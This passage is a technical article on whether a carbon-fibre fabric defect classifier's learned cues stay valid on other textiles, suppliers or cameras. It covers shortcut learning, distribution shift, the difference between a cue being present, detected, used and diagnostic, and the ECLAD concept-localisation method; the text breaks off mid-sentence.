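# Whether a defect classifier's visual cues stay valid on a new material or production source

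## Defect classifiers and what a change of material or source alters

A defect classifier is a program that assigns a photograph of a manufactured item to one of a few classes, such as "scratched" or "sound". Factories use these programs to inspect cloth, metal parts, solar panels and other products. Many are convolutional neural networks, which learn from photographs that people have labelled. Labelled defects are scarce because most items from a working production line are sound, and *A Comprehensive Survey for Real-World Industrial Defect Detection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) lists this scarcity among the field's standing problems. A plant that has collected defects in one material therefore has good reason to reuse its classifier on the next material, or with the next supplier, machine or camera. Whether it can do so depends on the cues the classifier learned. A cue is a visible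 pattern in the image that could inform the prediction, such as the dark line of a gap between two threads.

### From an image to class scores

A greyscale image is a grid of brightness values, usually from 0 for black to 255 for white. The first layer of a convolutional network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the brightness values under them and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, the filter's activation map, with large values wherever the image matches the pattern of the weights.

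A filter three pixels wide with weights 1, −2 and 1 gives 0 over plain cloth (brightness 120, 120, 120), 160 over a thin dark gap (120, 40, 120) and −160 over a bright line on dark cloth (40, 120, 40). The next step in the network usually replaces negative values with zero, so the filter responds to dark lines but not bright ones.

A real network learns its weights and has a great many filters, some of which may well respond to bright lines. Later layers apply their filters to the activation maps of earlier layers, so they respond to combinations: a line in a certain direction, a crossing of threads, a long curved ridge. At the end, a typical network averages each of its last activation maps into one number. Call the list of these numbers h. For each class k the network then computes

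z_k = w_k · h + b_k

where w_k and b_k are weights it learned for that class. The values z_k are the logits, the raw class scores, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. A further formula, the softmax, turns logits into shares that add up to one: logits of 4, 1 and 1 for gap, fold and normal become about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. The shares add up to one whatever the image shows. A photograph of an unfamiliar fabric, or of the factory floor, also comes out as some mixture of gap, fold and normal.

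### Why training rewards shortcuts

Training adjusts all the weights to make one number small, the average loss over the labelled examples:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

Here x_i is an image, y_i its label, f(x_i) the network's output, and ℓ a measure of how wrong that output is. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* calls this average the empirical risk and uses it to approximate the loss over all the data the model might encounter. No term depends on which part of the image led to the right answer. Using a cue that separates the classes in the training images therefore lowers the loss, even if the cue is unrelated to the defect.

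A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection with the defect. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons on images where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were elsewhere, because it had learned location. Shape would also have worked on the original images, as would the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on images made the same way as the training images could not have shown which of these rules the network had learned.

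The same thing happens outside toy experiments. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. In a textile plant, the equivalent might be a lamp that somebody replaced between photographing the sound samples and photographing the folded ones. Posada-Moreno, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0*, name stray markers and lighting that differs between classes as two such risks.

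### A classifier for carbon-fibre weave

The same group's classifier for defects in carbon-fibre fabric is a useful example. The fabric stiffens light plastic parts for aircraft and vehicles, and a fold or gap in it weakens the finished part. People still do most of the inspection by eye. According to Posada-Moreno and colleagues, existing automatic systems often fail silently when the defects look different or the textile has a different structure.

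RWTH Aachen University's public *image classification dataset on carbon fiber reinforcement quality control* (2023) contains image patches labelled as fold, gap or normal. The researchers used a plain weave weighing 200 grams per square metre, in which each thread passes over one crossing thread and under the next. They cut it into 300 mm squares, stacked the squares in pairs with a binder between them, and pressed 25 of these stacks into a three-dimensional form whose curves and edges made errors likely. A camera on a robotic arm then took 500 images of the shaped surfaces. The researchers cropped the images into patches of 341 by 384 pixels, converted them to greyscale, labelled them, and discarded those that were blurred or had poor contrast.

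The network, DenseNet121, is a standard convolutional design with 121 layers. It was trained on 80% of the data and made no mistakes on the other 20%.

The perfect score made the group suspicious. A gap is a very small cue, and the network might have been sorting the classes by something cruder, such as the average brightness of the patch. The group had randomly varied the patches' photometric properties during training, which should weaken a brightness shortcut but might not remove it. They therefore extracted the patterns that the network represents internally, and an expert matched the most important ones to folds and gaps.

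Another reason for caution, which the paper does not discuss, is that patches from the same stack may have been in both the training and test sets. Posada-Moreno and colleagues give a split ratio of 0.8 but do not report splitting by stack, and neither does the description RWTH Aachen University published with the data. With 25 stacks and 500 images, each stack supplied 20 images on average, and one image of 2048 by 1536 pixels has room for 24 patches of the stated size. A single stack may thus have contributed several hundred patches of the same two pieces of cloth. If patches were assigned to the test set at random, almost every test patch had others from its own stack in the training set. One long fold can run through several neighbouring patches. A network that has memorised how that fold looks in one patch will classify the next correctly, even if it has not learned what folds have in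 common.

The size of this effect varies a lot. *Toward an Optimal Configuration for Tree Species Classification from Bark Images* (Côté, 2026) measured it on bark photographs, with about 23 images per tree, close to the 20 per stack in the carbon data. When all images of a tree stayed on one side of the split, the best set-up identified the species in 94.9% of images. Splitting by image instead, with nothing else changed, raised this to 99.9%. A simpler classifier that processed the whole photograph at once rose from 91.9% to 99.2%. A classifier with an error rate of about 5% on unseen trees can therefore appear almost error-free when tested on trees it was trained on. This can happen even without exact copies, since *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports that vision models also memorise near-identical images.

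*Automated binary classification of hazelnut X-ray images* (2026), however, compared both ways of splitting across 17 methods and found no inflation. Mean balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, was 81.5% when kernels from the same acquisition could appear in both the training and test sets and 82.8% when they could not. The perfect score on carbon fibre may therefore be genuine, but the bark result seems more relevant because bark and woven cloth are both fine textures with many pictures per object. Splitting by physical unit is also established practice in industrial inspection. For example, Bai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) assembled 14 inspection datasets in *VISION Datasets* and kept images of the same unit together wherever the file names recorded a serial number.

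A split by stack would still measure only how well the classifier does on the next stack of the same weave, from the same press, under the same camera. Conditions that several groups share can still appear on both sides of such a split. For example, in *Environmental sensor readings in two crop disease image datasets identify the session* (2026), classifiers based on sensor readings and timestamps scored lower once no photo series had images on both sides of the split, but they stayed well above the trivial baseline. Several series shared a date, which could explain part of the remaining advantage.

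### The move to another textile

At the end of their carbon-fibre case, Posada-Moreno and colleagues suggest a use for the extracted patterns that they did not test. If experts want to adapt the model to other textiles, such as glass, aramid, basalt or flax, the patterns could help them check whether the network still detects the original cues on the new material.

The group that trained the carbon model also trained a separate DenseNet121 on a second material, glass-fibre fabric, again with perfect accuracy. The images came from RWTH Aachen University's *image classification dataset on tailored textiles quality control* (2023), which has six classes of 300 images each: punctures, broken threads, three kinds of binding error or pattern, and error-free cloth. None of these classes is a fold or a gap, so the group could not have scored the carbon model directly on these labels. It could still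 have run the carbon model on the glass images to see where the model's internal pattern for gaps appeared.

A change of fibre can change the fabric's colour. Carbon fibre is nearly black, glass fibre white or translucent, aramid yellow, basalt brown, and flax a pale straw colour. Converting the image to greyscale removes the differences in hue but not those in brightness. A gap looks darker than the threads around it only if it returns less light than they do, and with a pale fabric this depends on what lies underneath. A gap in glass fabric is a dark line over a dark table, but over a white table it may hardly show, and the filter with weights 1, −2 and 1 would then give almost no response.

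Gloss matters because carbon threads reflect light strongly in some directions, so the same weave can look bright or dark depending on the angle of the lamp, whereas flax is duller. Cheng and colleagues list metallic, transparent and highly reflective surfaces among the hard cases for imaging in general. The scale of the weave matters because a filter covers a fixed number of pixels. If a gap on the new cloth is three pixels wide instead of one, the example filter gives 0 in the middle of the gap (40, 40, 40) and 80 at its edge (120, 40, 40), which is half its earlier response. Defects may also take a different physical form, since a stiff fabric may not buckle as a soft one does. They may also become more or less common if the new fabric fits the curves of the press better or worse.

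Some of these changes occur without any new material. Another supplier's version of the same weave can differ in loom tension and yarn batch, and Cheng and colleagues also list lighting fluctuations, sensor noise, the position of the part and manufacturing tolerances. A change in the software that processes images between the camera and the network can matter too. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, studied a simple anomaly detector, a program that learns only from sound items and flags whatever lies far from them. They replaced the routine that shrinks the images with a better one, which smooths fine detail before shrinking. The products were the same and the image quality had improved, but the detector's miss rate, the share of defective items it passed as sound, rose from 4% to 26%. The detector had been using high-frequency detail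 that had little to do with the defects, and the better routine removed that detail. This was not a classifier of the carbon-fibre kind, and the size of the effect may not carry over.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Statisticians call any such difference between the training data and the data a model is now applied to a distribution shift, and they classify shifts by what changes and what stays fixed. Here, p denotes probabilities in the training data, q those on the new material, x an image and y its correct label. The definitions below follow *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025).

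Under covariate shift, the distribution of images changes but the correct label for any given image does not: q(x) ≠ p(x), but q(y | x) = p(y | x). Photographing the same carbon weave under a brighter lamp is one example. Changes in colour, gloss, weave scale, camera and image processing are mostly covariate shifts.

Label shift, also called prior probability shift, is a change in how common the classes are without a change in how each class looks (q(y) ≠ p(y), but q(x | y) = p(x | y)). For example, a stiffer batch of carbon fabric might fold in one patch out of ten, where the old batch folded in one out of fifty, but each fold would look the same as before.

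In concept shift, the relation between image and label changes, so q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x). In the pure case, the images stay the same. "Concept" here means the definition of the label, not a pattern inside a network. For example, a buyer of flax panels for furniture might accept a narrow gap that an aircraft manufacturer rejects in carbon, so the same picture would have a different correct label.

A change in the physical form of the defect does not fit easily into this scheme. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) uses a finer one, which separates acquisition shift, where the scanner or its settings change, from manifestation shift, where the disease itself takes a different form in the body. In textiles, the same fold under another camera would be an acquisition shift, and a fold with a different shape would be a manifestation shift. A plant can undo an acquisition shift by going back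 to its old camera. According to the paper, there is little hope of correcting for manifestation shift without strong assumptions about how the appearance differs.

Covariate shift leaves the correct label for each full image unchanged, but a classifier may use only one or two cues in the image, and how well those cues predict the label can change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of carbon patches with a thin dark line contain a gap, but only 30% of such flax patches do, because flax yarn varies in thickness and casts small shadows. An expert who saw the full image would label both materials by the same rule, but a classifier that uses the dark line would raise many false alarms on flax.

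In practice, a move from carbon to flax would probably bring several kinds of shift at once, which are hard to distinguish using only the classifier's predictions. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) points out that a change in the look of the images can affect a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in how common the disease is. If the share of "gap" predictions doubles on flax, there may be twice as many gaps, or the classifier may be mistaking shadows cast by the yarn for gaps. These causes need different remedies. Light recalibration of the outputs is often enough when only the class frequencies have changed.

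In the worst case, no analysis of the new images helps. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a hypothetical case in which the images stay exactly the same but every label flips. Every correct prediction would become wrong, but no statistic of the images would change. A changed standard for acceptable gaps is a mild version of this, and discovering it from the data requires labeling patches of the new cloth.

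## Four claims hidden in "the cue is still valid"

Suppose an engineer tries the carbon-fibre classifier on glass fabric and reports that "the gap cue is still valid". This could mean that gaps are visible in the new photographs, that the network still represents them as gaps, that its predictions still depend on them, or that a gap in glass fabric still makes a part defective. Any of these claims can be true while another is false, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

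### What each claim is about

A cue is *present* if the pattern is visible in the image. This claim concerns only the photograph, so a person can check it without the network, for example by marking the pixels that show a gap in fabric. A defect can exist without its cue, as when a gap in white glass fabric is photographed on a white table and may not be visible. If someone can find the gap by holding the cloth up to a window but cannot find it in the photograph, the cue is not present.

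A cue is *detected* if the network represents it as it did before. The internal activation pattern that people matched to gaps on carbon should also appear at gaps on glass. If an expert marks a gap and the pattern does not appear at the marked pixels, the cue was not detected in that image.

A cue is *used* if the network would choose another class when the cue was removed and the rest of the image stayed the same. This is a claim about the network's output, so an engineer can refute it by editing the gap out of a photograph and getting the same prediction. Influence also comes in degrees, so *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) measures it by how far the predicted class's score falls when the cue is removed.

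A cue is *diagnostic* if it still indicates a defect, meaning that P(defect | cue) exceeds P(defect | no cue) by a margin large enough to act on. This claim is about the cloth and the buyer's standard for accepting or rejecting it, so no observation of the network can refute it. Inspectors can refute it by examining patches that show the cue and finding defects no more often than in patches without it.

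Psychologists who study human judgement draw similar lines. In Egon Brunswik's lens model, a judge infers something hidden, such as a patient's condition, from visible cues. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* gives the regression version of the model as two equations over the same cues X_j:

Y_e = Σ β_e,j X_j + ε_e

Y_i = Σ β_i,j X_j + ε_i

Y_e is the true state, Y_i is the judgement, and the ε terms are errors. The coefficient β_e,j expresses how strongly cue j goes with the true state, which corresponds to diagnostic value, and β_i,j expresses how much weight the judge gives the cue, which corresponds to use. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, a study of nurses' risk assessments, has a third term, "achievement", for the correlation between judgement and truth, the counterpart of a classifier's accuracy. David Funder's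 model of personality judgement comes closest to the four claims. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* describes the model as requiring, for an accurate impression, cues that are relevant, available to the observer, detected and used.

People can adjust their weights when a cue stops predicting. Forsgren, Mandl and Karreskog Rehbinder (2025), in *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness*, had about 900 participants choose among three shapes in 40 rounds, and varied how often a hint, such as a pre-selected option, pointed to the best choice. Participants saw the payoffs after every round, and they followed the hint in proportion to how well it predicted the best option. A classifier in a plant usually gets no such feedback, and its weights stay fixed after training. A move from carbon to flax can therefore change β_e,j while β_i,j remains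 the same.

### Cases that separate the claims

If the plant photographs glass fabric on a light table, a gap lets the light through and appears as a thin bright line that any inspector would notice. The dark-line filter from the earlier example would not respond to it. If the network's pattern for gaps depends on such filters, the gap is present but not detected, and the patch will probably pass as sound.

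Whether this counts as a failure of detection depends on how the engineer described the cue. The photograph shows a "visible gap between threads" but not a "dark line between threads". Either description is defensible, but the engineer should choose one before looking at the new images, because afterwards it is too easy to pick whichever fits the result.

Something similar seems to happen with real parts. Bauer, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing*, photographed 46 used gearbox parts and labelled 15,588 image patches as acceptable or not. They scored classifiers by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects caught. With a random train-test split, all fully trained models averaged above 96%. When the test parts belonged to a category absent from training, such as splines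 or synchroniser rings, the averages were between 63% and 71%.

To look for causes, the group drew heat maps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to mark the regions that most affect a class score. They suspected that one wrongly judged patch contained signs of wear that the model did not recognise. A flat heat map would fit that explanation, but it would fit equally well if the network represented the wear and gave it no weight, since the gradients measure effect on the output. The group chose only a handful of patches to examine, so the maps suggest a failure but do not show how common it is.

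A network can represent a gap without the gap affecting its prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gap in carbon gives logits of 4 for "gap" and 1 for "normal". On a new cloth with a coarse, even texture, the same gap still gives 4 for "gap", but the texture raises "normal" to 6, so the patch passes as sound. Without the gap, the "gap" logit would drop to 1 and the prediction would still be "normal".

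Backgrounds have an advantage over gaps because they fill the image, while a gap covers only a few pixels. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that how much a vision model uses a feature depends on how well the feature predicts the label and on its availability, which is roughly how easily the network can extract it. The experiments included manipulated image backgrounds.

In some patches of its original material, the carbon model represented a gap but other evidence outweighed it. Posada-Moreno and colleagues found the model's gap concept in patches labelled "fold", where bending had forced the threads apart, and concluded that the model prioritised the fold cues. They also found the concept in patches labelled "normal", some of which did contain gaps of various sizes. The model made no mistakes on the test set, so it must have classified any such patch in that set as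 "normal" despite representing the gap. The group considered these patches possible labelling errors. Whether the labels were wrong or the gaps were small enough to accept is a question about diagnostic value, which only somebody who knows the standard for the cloth can settle.

Gröbner, Arnold and Clement (2026) give more direct evidence in *Representation Is Not Reliance* that a network can represent a cue it has had no reason to use. They isolated the internal patterns for a shortcut in one model and looked for the same patterns in a second model, whose training data lacked the shortcut. The patterns were still separable in the second model and appeared in coherent regions of the image. Finding the gap concept on glass therefore cannot establish that the prediction depends on that concept.

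An open weave produces the opposite error. Some glass fabrics have regular holes by design. A network trained on tightly woven carbon may mistake such a hole for a gap, since both can be dark, narrow and bordered by threads. The cue is present, the network detects it and the prediction uses it, but sound patches have holes too, so the network raises a false alarm. Bauer and colleagues describe a comparable patch from a slightly worn cast part. Its surface irregularities resembled defects in the training data, but people had judged the part acceptable.

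Their labels also show how much diagnostic value can depend on the standard. Light scratches counted as acceptable and larger ones did not, but many patches fell in between. When Bauer and colleagues reviewed 635 patches on which the models were unsure, they changed 106 labels.

Finally, a prediction can be correct because of another cue. If inspectors put a chalk mark beside every gap they find, on carbon and later on glass, the network may learn the mark instead of the gap. It would then classify marked gaps in glass correctly but fail on gaps in unmarked cloth. As with the stars and moons, only images that separate the two cues can reveal this. The formal definition in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) compares two features by the model's performance on samples where they conflict. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a similar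 test on pictures of clothing, in which one version of each image keeps only the garment and another keeps only the shortcut, such as a coloured patch. The textile versions would show a gap without chalk and chalk without a gap.

The other cue, bunched threads, is not necessarily a shortcut, because a gap often causes the threads beside it to bunch up. A network that relies on the bunching may well keep working after a change of inspector, whereas one that relies on the chalk mark would not.

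The table lists these cases and the gap that isn't visible in the photograph. "Diagnostic" means that the cue, wherever it is visible, still indicates a defect on that material.

| Case | Present | Detected | Used | Diagnostic | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in carbon, as in training | yes | yes | yes | yes | none |
| Gap in white glass on a white table | no | no | no | yes | miss |
| Gap in glass on a light table | yes | no | no | yes | miss |
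| Gap outweighed by the new background | yes | yes | no | yes | miss |
| Ordinary holes in an open weave | yes | yes | yes | no | false alarm |
| Gap classified by its chalk mark | yes | yes or no | no | yes | none while inspectors keep marking |

Three rows end in a missed defect, so an engineer who knows only that the classifier passed a defective part cannot tell which row applies.

### Whether use requires detection

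The claims in the columns only partly form a chain in which each needs the one before it, so an engineer can't always stop testing at the first failure. A gap can change the output only by changing some activations, because information from the pixels has no other route. But those activations need not belong to the concept that people matched to gaps on carbon. On the light table, a pattern that used to respond to glossy threads might respond to the bright line and raise the "gap" score. The model would then use the gap in its prediction without detecting it in the sense defined above.

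Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show how much the information a network uses can differ from the information that can be read from its activations. They trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of small patches, to count black shapes on an empty background, and it reached 100% accuracy. They then ran it on a picture with two shapes and on a copy with one shape removed. They copied a single patch's activations from one run into the other, one layer at a time, and checked whether the predicted count changed.

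In the middle layers, copying the activations from the patch of the shape that both pictures shared changed the predicted count from one to two. Yet a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read the count from a patch's activations, did poorly on the shape patches at that depth. In the final layers, the probe read the count from such patches with more than 90% accuracy, but copying their activations no longer changed the prediction. The same general pattern held in 20 pairs of pictures.

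This was a toy task, and a linear probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form. The patches may also have carried an intermediate signal rather than the count itself. Still, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a similar result in a larger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which handles images and text. Probe and intervention tests identified an internal direction that affected the output far more than any of 100 random directions of equal size. But reading that direction alone distinguished two kinds of task with only 54% accuracy, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions.

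Looking for a cue only at its own position can also miss its influence in later layers. Wang and Lu took cues that they knew affected a prediction and replaced the activations at each cue's position with those from a version of the image without the cue. In early layers, this removed most of the effect. In 86% to 93% of cases, depending on the dataset and network, it stopped doing so from some depth onward, typically around 60% of the way through the network. An engineer who finds no gap concept at the gap's position in a late layer should therefore still test directly whether the classifier uses the gap.

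Diagnostic value is separate from the chain. Gaps in glass can still weaken parts whether or not any network responds to them. A diagnostic cue can be worth knowing about even if the prediction does not use it. If the network represents the cue, a map of it can direct a human inspector to the right spot, and the classifier may be easier to repair.

The evidence for this comes from Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs in which most waterbirds appear over water and most land birds over land, so a classifier can use the background instead of the bird. Wang and Lu report that accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 75.8% after standard training, and that retraining only the last layer on a balanced set of images raised it to 89.8%. The earlier layers did not change, so they must already have represented much of the information about the birds, and the original last layer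 must have given it too little weight. On UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts, the same retraining raised accuracy on the worst group from 47.7% to 66.2%, which still leaves about a third of that group misclassified.

### A wrong cue and an incomplete set of cues

A new material can also have defects for which the classifier never learned a cue. The carbon model was not trained on the punctures, broken threads and binding faults in the glass-fibre dataset, so even if its cues for gaps and folds passed every test on glass, the classifier would still miss defects.

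A cue is wrong on the new material if P(defect | cue) has fallen to about the rate for other patches, as with the holes in the open weave, and alarms based on it are then unreliable. The set of cues is incomplete if P(at least one learned cue | defect) has fallen, which makes the absence of an alarm unreliable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 defective glass patches have gaps and 40 have other faults that resemble neither gaps nor folds. A classifier that finds every gap will still miss 40% of the defective patches. It also cannot report a fault as unfamiliar, because it can only choose between gap, fold and normal.

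Old cues may cover part of the new set by chance. A puncture is a small hole between displaced threads, so the gap concept might respond to it, and the classifier would then correctly flag a defect but give it the wrong label. In the model trained on glass, Posada-Moreno and colleagues found the puncture concept at the beginning of broken threads, which makes sense because a puncture can break a thread. The old cues are less likely to catch binding faults. Several of the glass classes contain the same binding thread and differ in whether its rows are 11 mm apart, 22 mm apart or missing. A missing thread may not leave anything that looks like a gap or a fold.

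Inspectors can find a wrong cue by looking at the patches where it appears. An incomplete set of cues shows up only among the patches that the classifier passed as sound, or in finished parts that fail later. A plant that checks only the patches the classifier flags could run for months without noticing that cues are missing.

### The objection that only accuracy matters

A plant manager might reply that none of this is necessary, because the plant needs low miss and false-alarm rates on the new cloth, and a labelled test measures both directly. The test also covers cues nobody has thought to name, including those for new defects. This is largely correct for deciding whether to use the classifier on that cloth under those conditions, and a good concept map could not outweigh a bad miss rate.

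But the engineer can't tell from a miss rate what to repair. If a gap is invisible on a white table, the plant needs a darker table, and retraining on the old photographs would not help. For bright gaps on a light table, inverting the greyscale values might be enough, although this would also invert everything else in the image. If other cues outweigh the gap, the last layer needs new weights. The open weave needs a different cue, perhaps a break in the regular spacing of the holes, and labelled examples to learn it from. If punctures are the problem, the plant has to collect examples of them.

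A general remedy can have very uneven results that a mean score doesn't show. Bauer and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pulls the internal representations of all defective patches together, whatever part they show. On unseen categories of parts, the mean F1 rose from about 71% to 76%. Most of the gain came from one category, synchroniser bodies. Scores for splines remained poor, and those for synchroniser collars and rings each fell by about a percentage point.

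Checking each claim takes an engineer's time, and where fresh labels are easy to get, retraining the whole network on the new cloth may take less work than finding out why the old network failed. Such cases are probably the exception, because labelled defects are scarce.

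## How concept localisation finds a learned cue in an image

To find out whether the carbon-fibre classifier detects the gaps in a piece of glass fabric, an engineer needs a map of the pixels that the network represents in the same way as it represented gaps in carbon. The predicted class and a Grad-CAM heat map are not enough, because both reflect only the cues that affect the output.

Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe (2022) introduced ECLAD (Extracting Concepts with Local Aggregated Descriptors), a method for drawing such maps. It works on a trained network and needs no labelled cues. It groups the pixels of many images by the activations they produce, and people then inspect each group to decide which cue, if any, it matches. The gap concept in the carbon-fibre model came from a faster variant that Posada-Moreno and colleagues published in 2023.

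### One descriptor per pixel

A classifier's activation maps are fine grids in early layers and coarser in later ones. ECLAD combines maps from several layers to describe each pixel at several scales.

Let f_l(x) stand for the activation maps of layer l when the network processes image x. The descriptor of the whole image is

d_x = [U(f_l1(x)), U(f_l2(x)), …, U(f_ln(x))]

U enlarges each map to the height and width of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in new values as weighted averages of the nearest old ones. The square brackets mean that ECLAD stacks the enlarged maps. The descriptor of one pixel, d_x(a,b), is the list of values at row a and column b in all the stacked maps.

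For DenseNet121, the ECLAD paper uses four layers: the three transition layers between the main blocks and one layer at the end of the last block. In the standard version of this network, these layers have 128, 256, 512 and 32 maps, so each pixel gets a list of 928 numbers. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, the grids are 56, 28, 14 and 7 cells wide. Each cell of the coarsest grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, far wider than a gap, so the exact position of a gap has to come from the finer grids. The coarse grids add context, such as whether a dark line runs through flat cloth or along a fold.

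The formula does not weight the layers individually. More than half of the 928 numbers come from the third layer, and layers with larger activations have more influence when ECLAD compares descriptors.

### From descriptors to concepts

ECLAD then clusters the descriptors with k-means, which looks for a chosen number of centroids such that each descriptor lies close to one of them. Each centroid is the average descriptor of its cluster and defines a concept. Two hundred images of 224 by 224 pixels contain about ten million descriptors, too many to hold in memory comfortably, so ECLAD uses minibatch k-means. It takes a few images at a time, assigns each of their descriptors to the nearest centroid, moves the centroids towards the descriptors they received, and repeats this with the next few images. In the main experiments, Posada-Moreno and colleagues used two images per batch, up to 200 images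 per class and ten centroids.

Once the centroids γ_1, γ_2, … are fixed, the mask of concept j in any image is

m_x^j(a,b) = 1 if γ_j is the centroid nearest to d_x(a,b), and 0 otherwise.

In a simplified example, descriptors have only two numbers and there are three centroids: plain weave at (1, 2), gap at (8, 1) and fold at (2, 9). A pixel with descriptor (6, 2) is 2.2 away from the gap centroid, 5 from plain weave and 8.1 from fold, so ECLAD marks it as gap. A pixel at (3, 2) is 2 away from plain weave and 5.1 from gap, so ECLAD marks it as plain weave. ECLAD assigns every pixel to its nearest centroid, however distant that centroid is, because the rule has no "none of these" option.

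The same rule works on a new photograph without labels or retraining. The engineer runs the network once, builds the descriptors and compares them with the stored centroids.

ECLAD identifies each cluster only by a number. It also produces example images in which it darkens everything outside the mask, and a person who knows the product names the cluster from the areas left bright. In the carbon model, an expert recognised gaps in the examples for "Concept 8", so it became the gap concept. Because the name is a human judgement about a group of pixels, it can be too narrow or too broad.

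### The original importance score

A mask shows where a concept appears, but not whether the concept affects the prediction. ECLAD estimates this with an importance score based on gradients. The gradient of a class score with respect to an activation is the rate at which the score rises when that activation rises slightly. ECLAD computes these gradients for class k in each chosen layer, then enlarges and stacks them like the activations, which gives a list G_x^k(a,b) for each pixel. The sensitivity of the pixel is the product of the two lists, added up over their entries:

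s_x^k(a,b) = G_x^k(a,b) · d_x(a,b)

A positive value means, roughly, that the activations at this pixel push the prediction towards class k. For each concept j, ECLAD then takes the difference of two averages:

CS_j^k = (mean of s^k over the concept's pixels in images of class k) − (mean of s^k over its pixels in all other images)

The final score, RI_j, is the difference for the class where it is largest in absolute value, divided by the largest difference found for any concept and class. The score lies between −1 and 1.

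The subtraction removes concepts that have the same effect everywhere. Suppose pixels of the gap concept have a mean sensitivity towards "gap" of 0.6 in patches labelled "gap" and 0.1 in the others, a difference of 0.5. Plain weave has 0.2 in both groups, so its difference is zero. If the largest difference in the model is 1.0, for a fold concept, the gap concept gets a score of 0.5.

A concept can change predictions and still score near zero. In the earlier example, the coarse texture that outweighs the gaps raises the "normal" logit in every patch of the new cloth. If it does so equally in all classes, the subtraction cancels its effect, and the texture looks unimportant even though it causes the misses.

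### The cheaper score of 2023

The 2023 variant keeps the descriptors, centroids and masks but replaces the score. Posada-Moreno and colleagues first reduce the network's logits y to a single number:

g(y) = ‖y1ᵀ − 1yᵀ‖

Here 1 is a column of ones, so the matrix inside the bars contains the difference between every pair of logits. If the bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries, g equals the standard deviation of the logits times √2 times the number of classes. Logits of 4, 1 and 1 then give a value of 6, and three equal logits give 0. Another common reading of the bars, the largest singular value, differs only by a constant factor that later cancels. Either way, g measures how far apart the logits are, regardless of which class has the highest.

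The next step takes the gradient of g with respect to the brightness of each pixel in the image and adds up its absolute values over the concept's mask:

r_x^j = Σ |∂g(f(x)) / ∂x(a,b)|, summed over all pixels with m_x^j(a,b) = 1

The importance score I_j is the average of r_x^j over all images in which concept j marks at least one pixel, divided by the highest such average for any concept. It lies between 0 and 1.

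The new score saves fewer network runs than the 2023 paper claims. According to that paper, the original score needs one run for every combination of concept and class, or 30 runs per image for the carbon model, which has ten concepts and three classes. The ECLAD paper counts only one run per class for scoring, regardless of the number of concepts. On that count, the new score needs one run instead of three for the carbon model and one instead of six for the glass-fibre model, which still helps with large datasets.

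The score that takes less compute, r, also grows with the marked area because it sums over pixels, whereas the original score averages over them. For example, a fold might cover 6,000 pixels of a patch with an average absolute gradient of 1, and a gap might cover 420 pixels with an average of 2. The sums are 6,000 and 840. If the fold has the highest score in the model, the gap scores 0.14 relative to it, although each of the gap's pixels has twice the effect. Dividing each sum by the number of marked pixels would correct this, but it would also hide that a large cue may matter because it is large. It would be sensible to report the sum, the per-pixel average and the marked area together.

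Because the score uses absolute values, evidence for "gap" and evidence against it both raise the score, and small random gradients add up instead of cancelling out. The average also includes images in which a concept marks only a few stray pixels, so scattered false detections lower a concept's score below what its real occurrences would give it.

Both scores are relative to the strongest concept, so they are hard to compare across materials. If folds are the strongest concept and their sum doubles on a new cloth while the sum for gaps stays the same, the score for gaps halves, for example from 0.14 to 0.07. The network would seem to respond less to gaps, although only its response to folds had changed. The unscaled values avoid this problem, at least if the gaps cover a similar area on both materials. Even then, a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to an image, so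 it may not predict the effect of removing a gap altogether.

### Testing the maps on generated images

Concept maps are hard to check on real photographs because nobody knows for certain which patterns a network has learned. In the ECLAD paper, Posada-Moreno and colleagues therefore generated six datasets of simple images, with 200 images per class, and chose what separated the classes. They also stored the exact mask of every element in every image.

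In the dataset AB, one class contains a letter A with a cork texture and the other a green letter B. Both classes also have a textured background and a plus sign that does not distinguish them. ABplus adds more distracting symbols. In Big-Small, the classes differ only in letter size, and in colorGB, only in whether one letter is blue or green. The task in isA is to separate A from seven other letters, and the task in CO is to separate C from O when both have the same texture.

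The group trained five network designs on these datasets, starting each from 20 random states, and applied three methods to the trained networks. ACE, an earlier method, cuts images into segments, runs each segment through the network and clusters the activations. It doesn't produce maps, so the group derived them by testing each segment of an image for each concept. ConceptShap trains an extra layer that compresses the activations into a few dimensions, and treats each dimension as a concept.

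To match concepts with image elements, the group measured how far each pixel of one mask lies from the nearest pixel of the other, added up these distances in both directions, and averaged over images. Each concept went to its closest element. It counted as aligned if this element separates the classes and the distance was below a threshold. Two measures followed from this:

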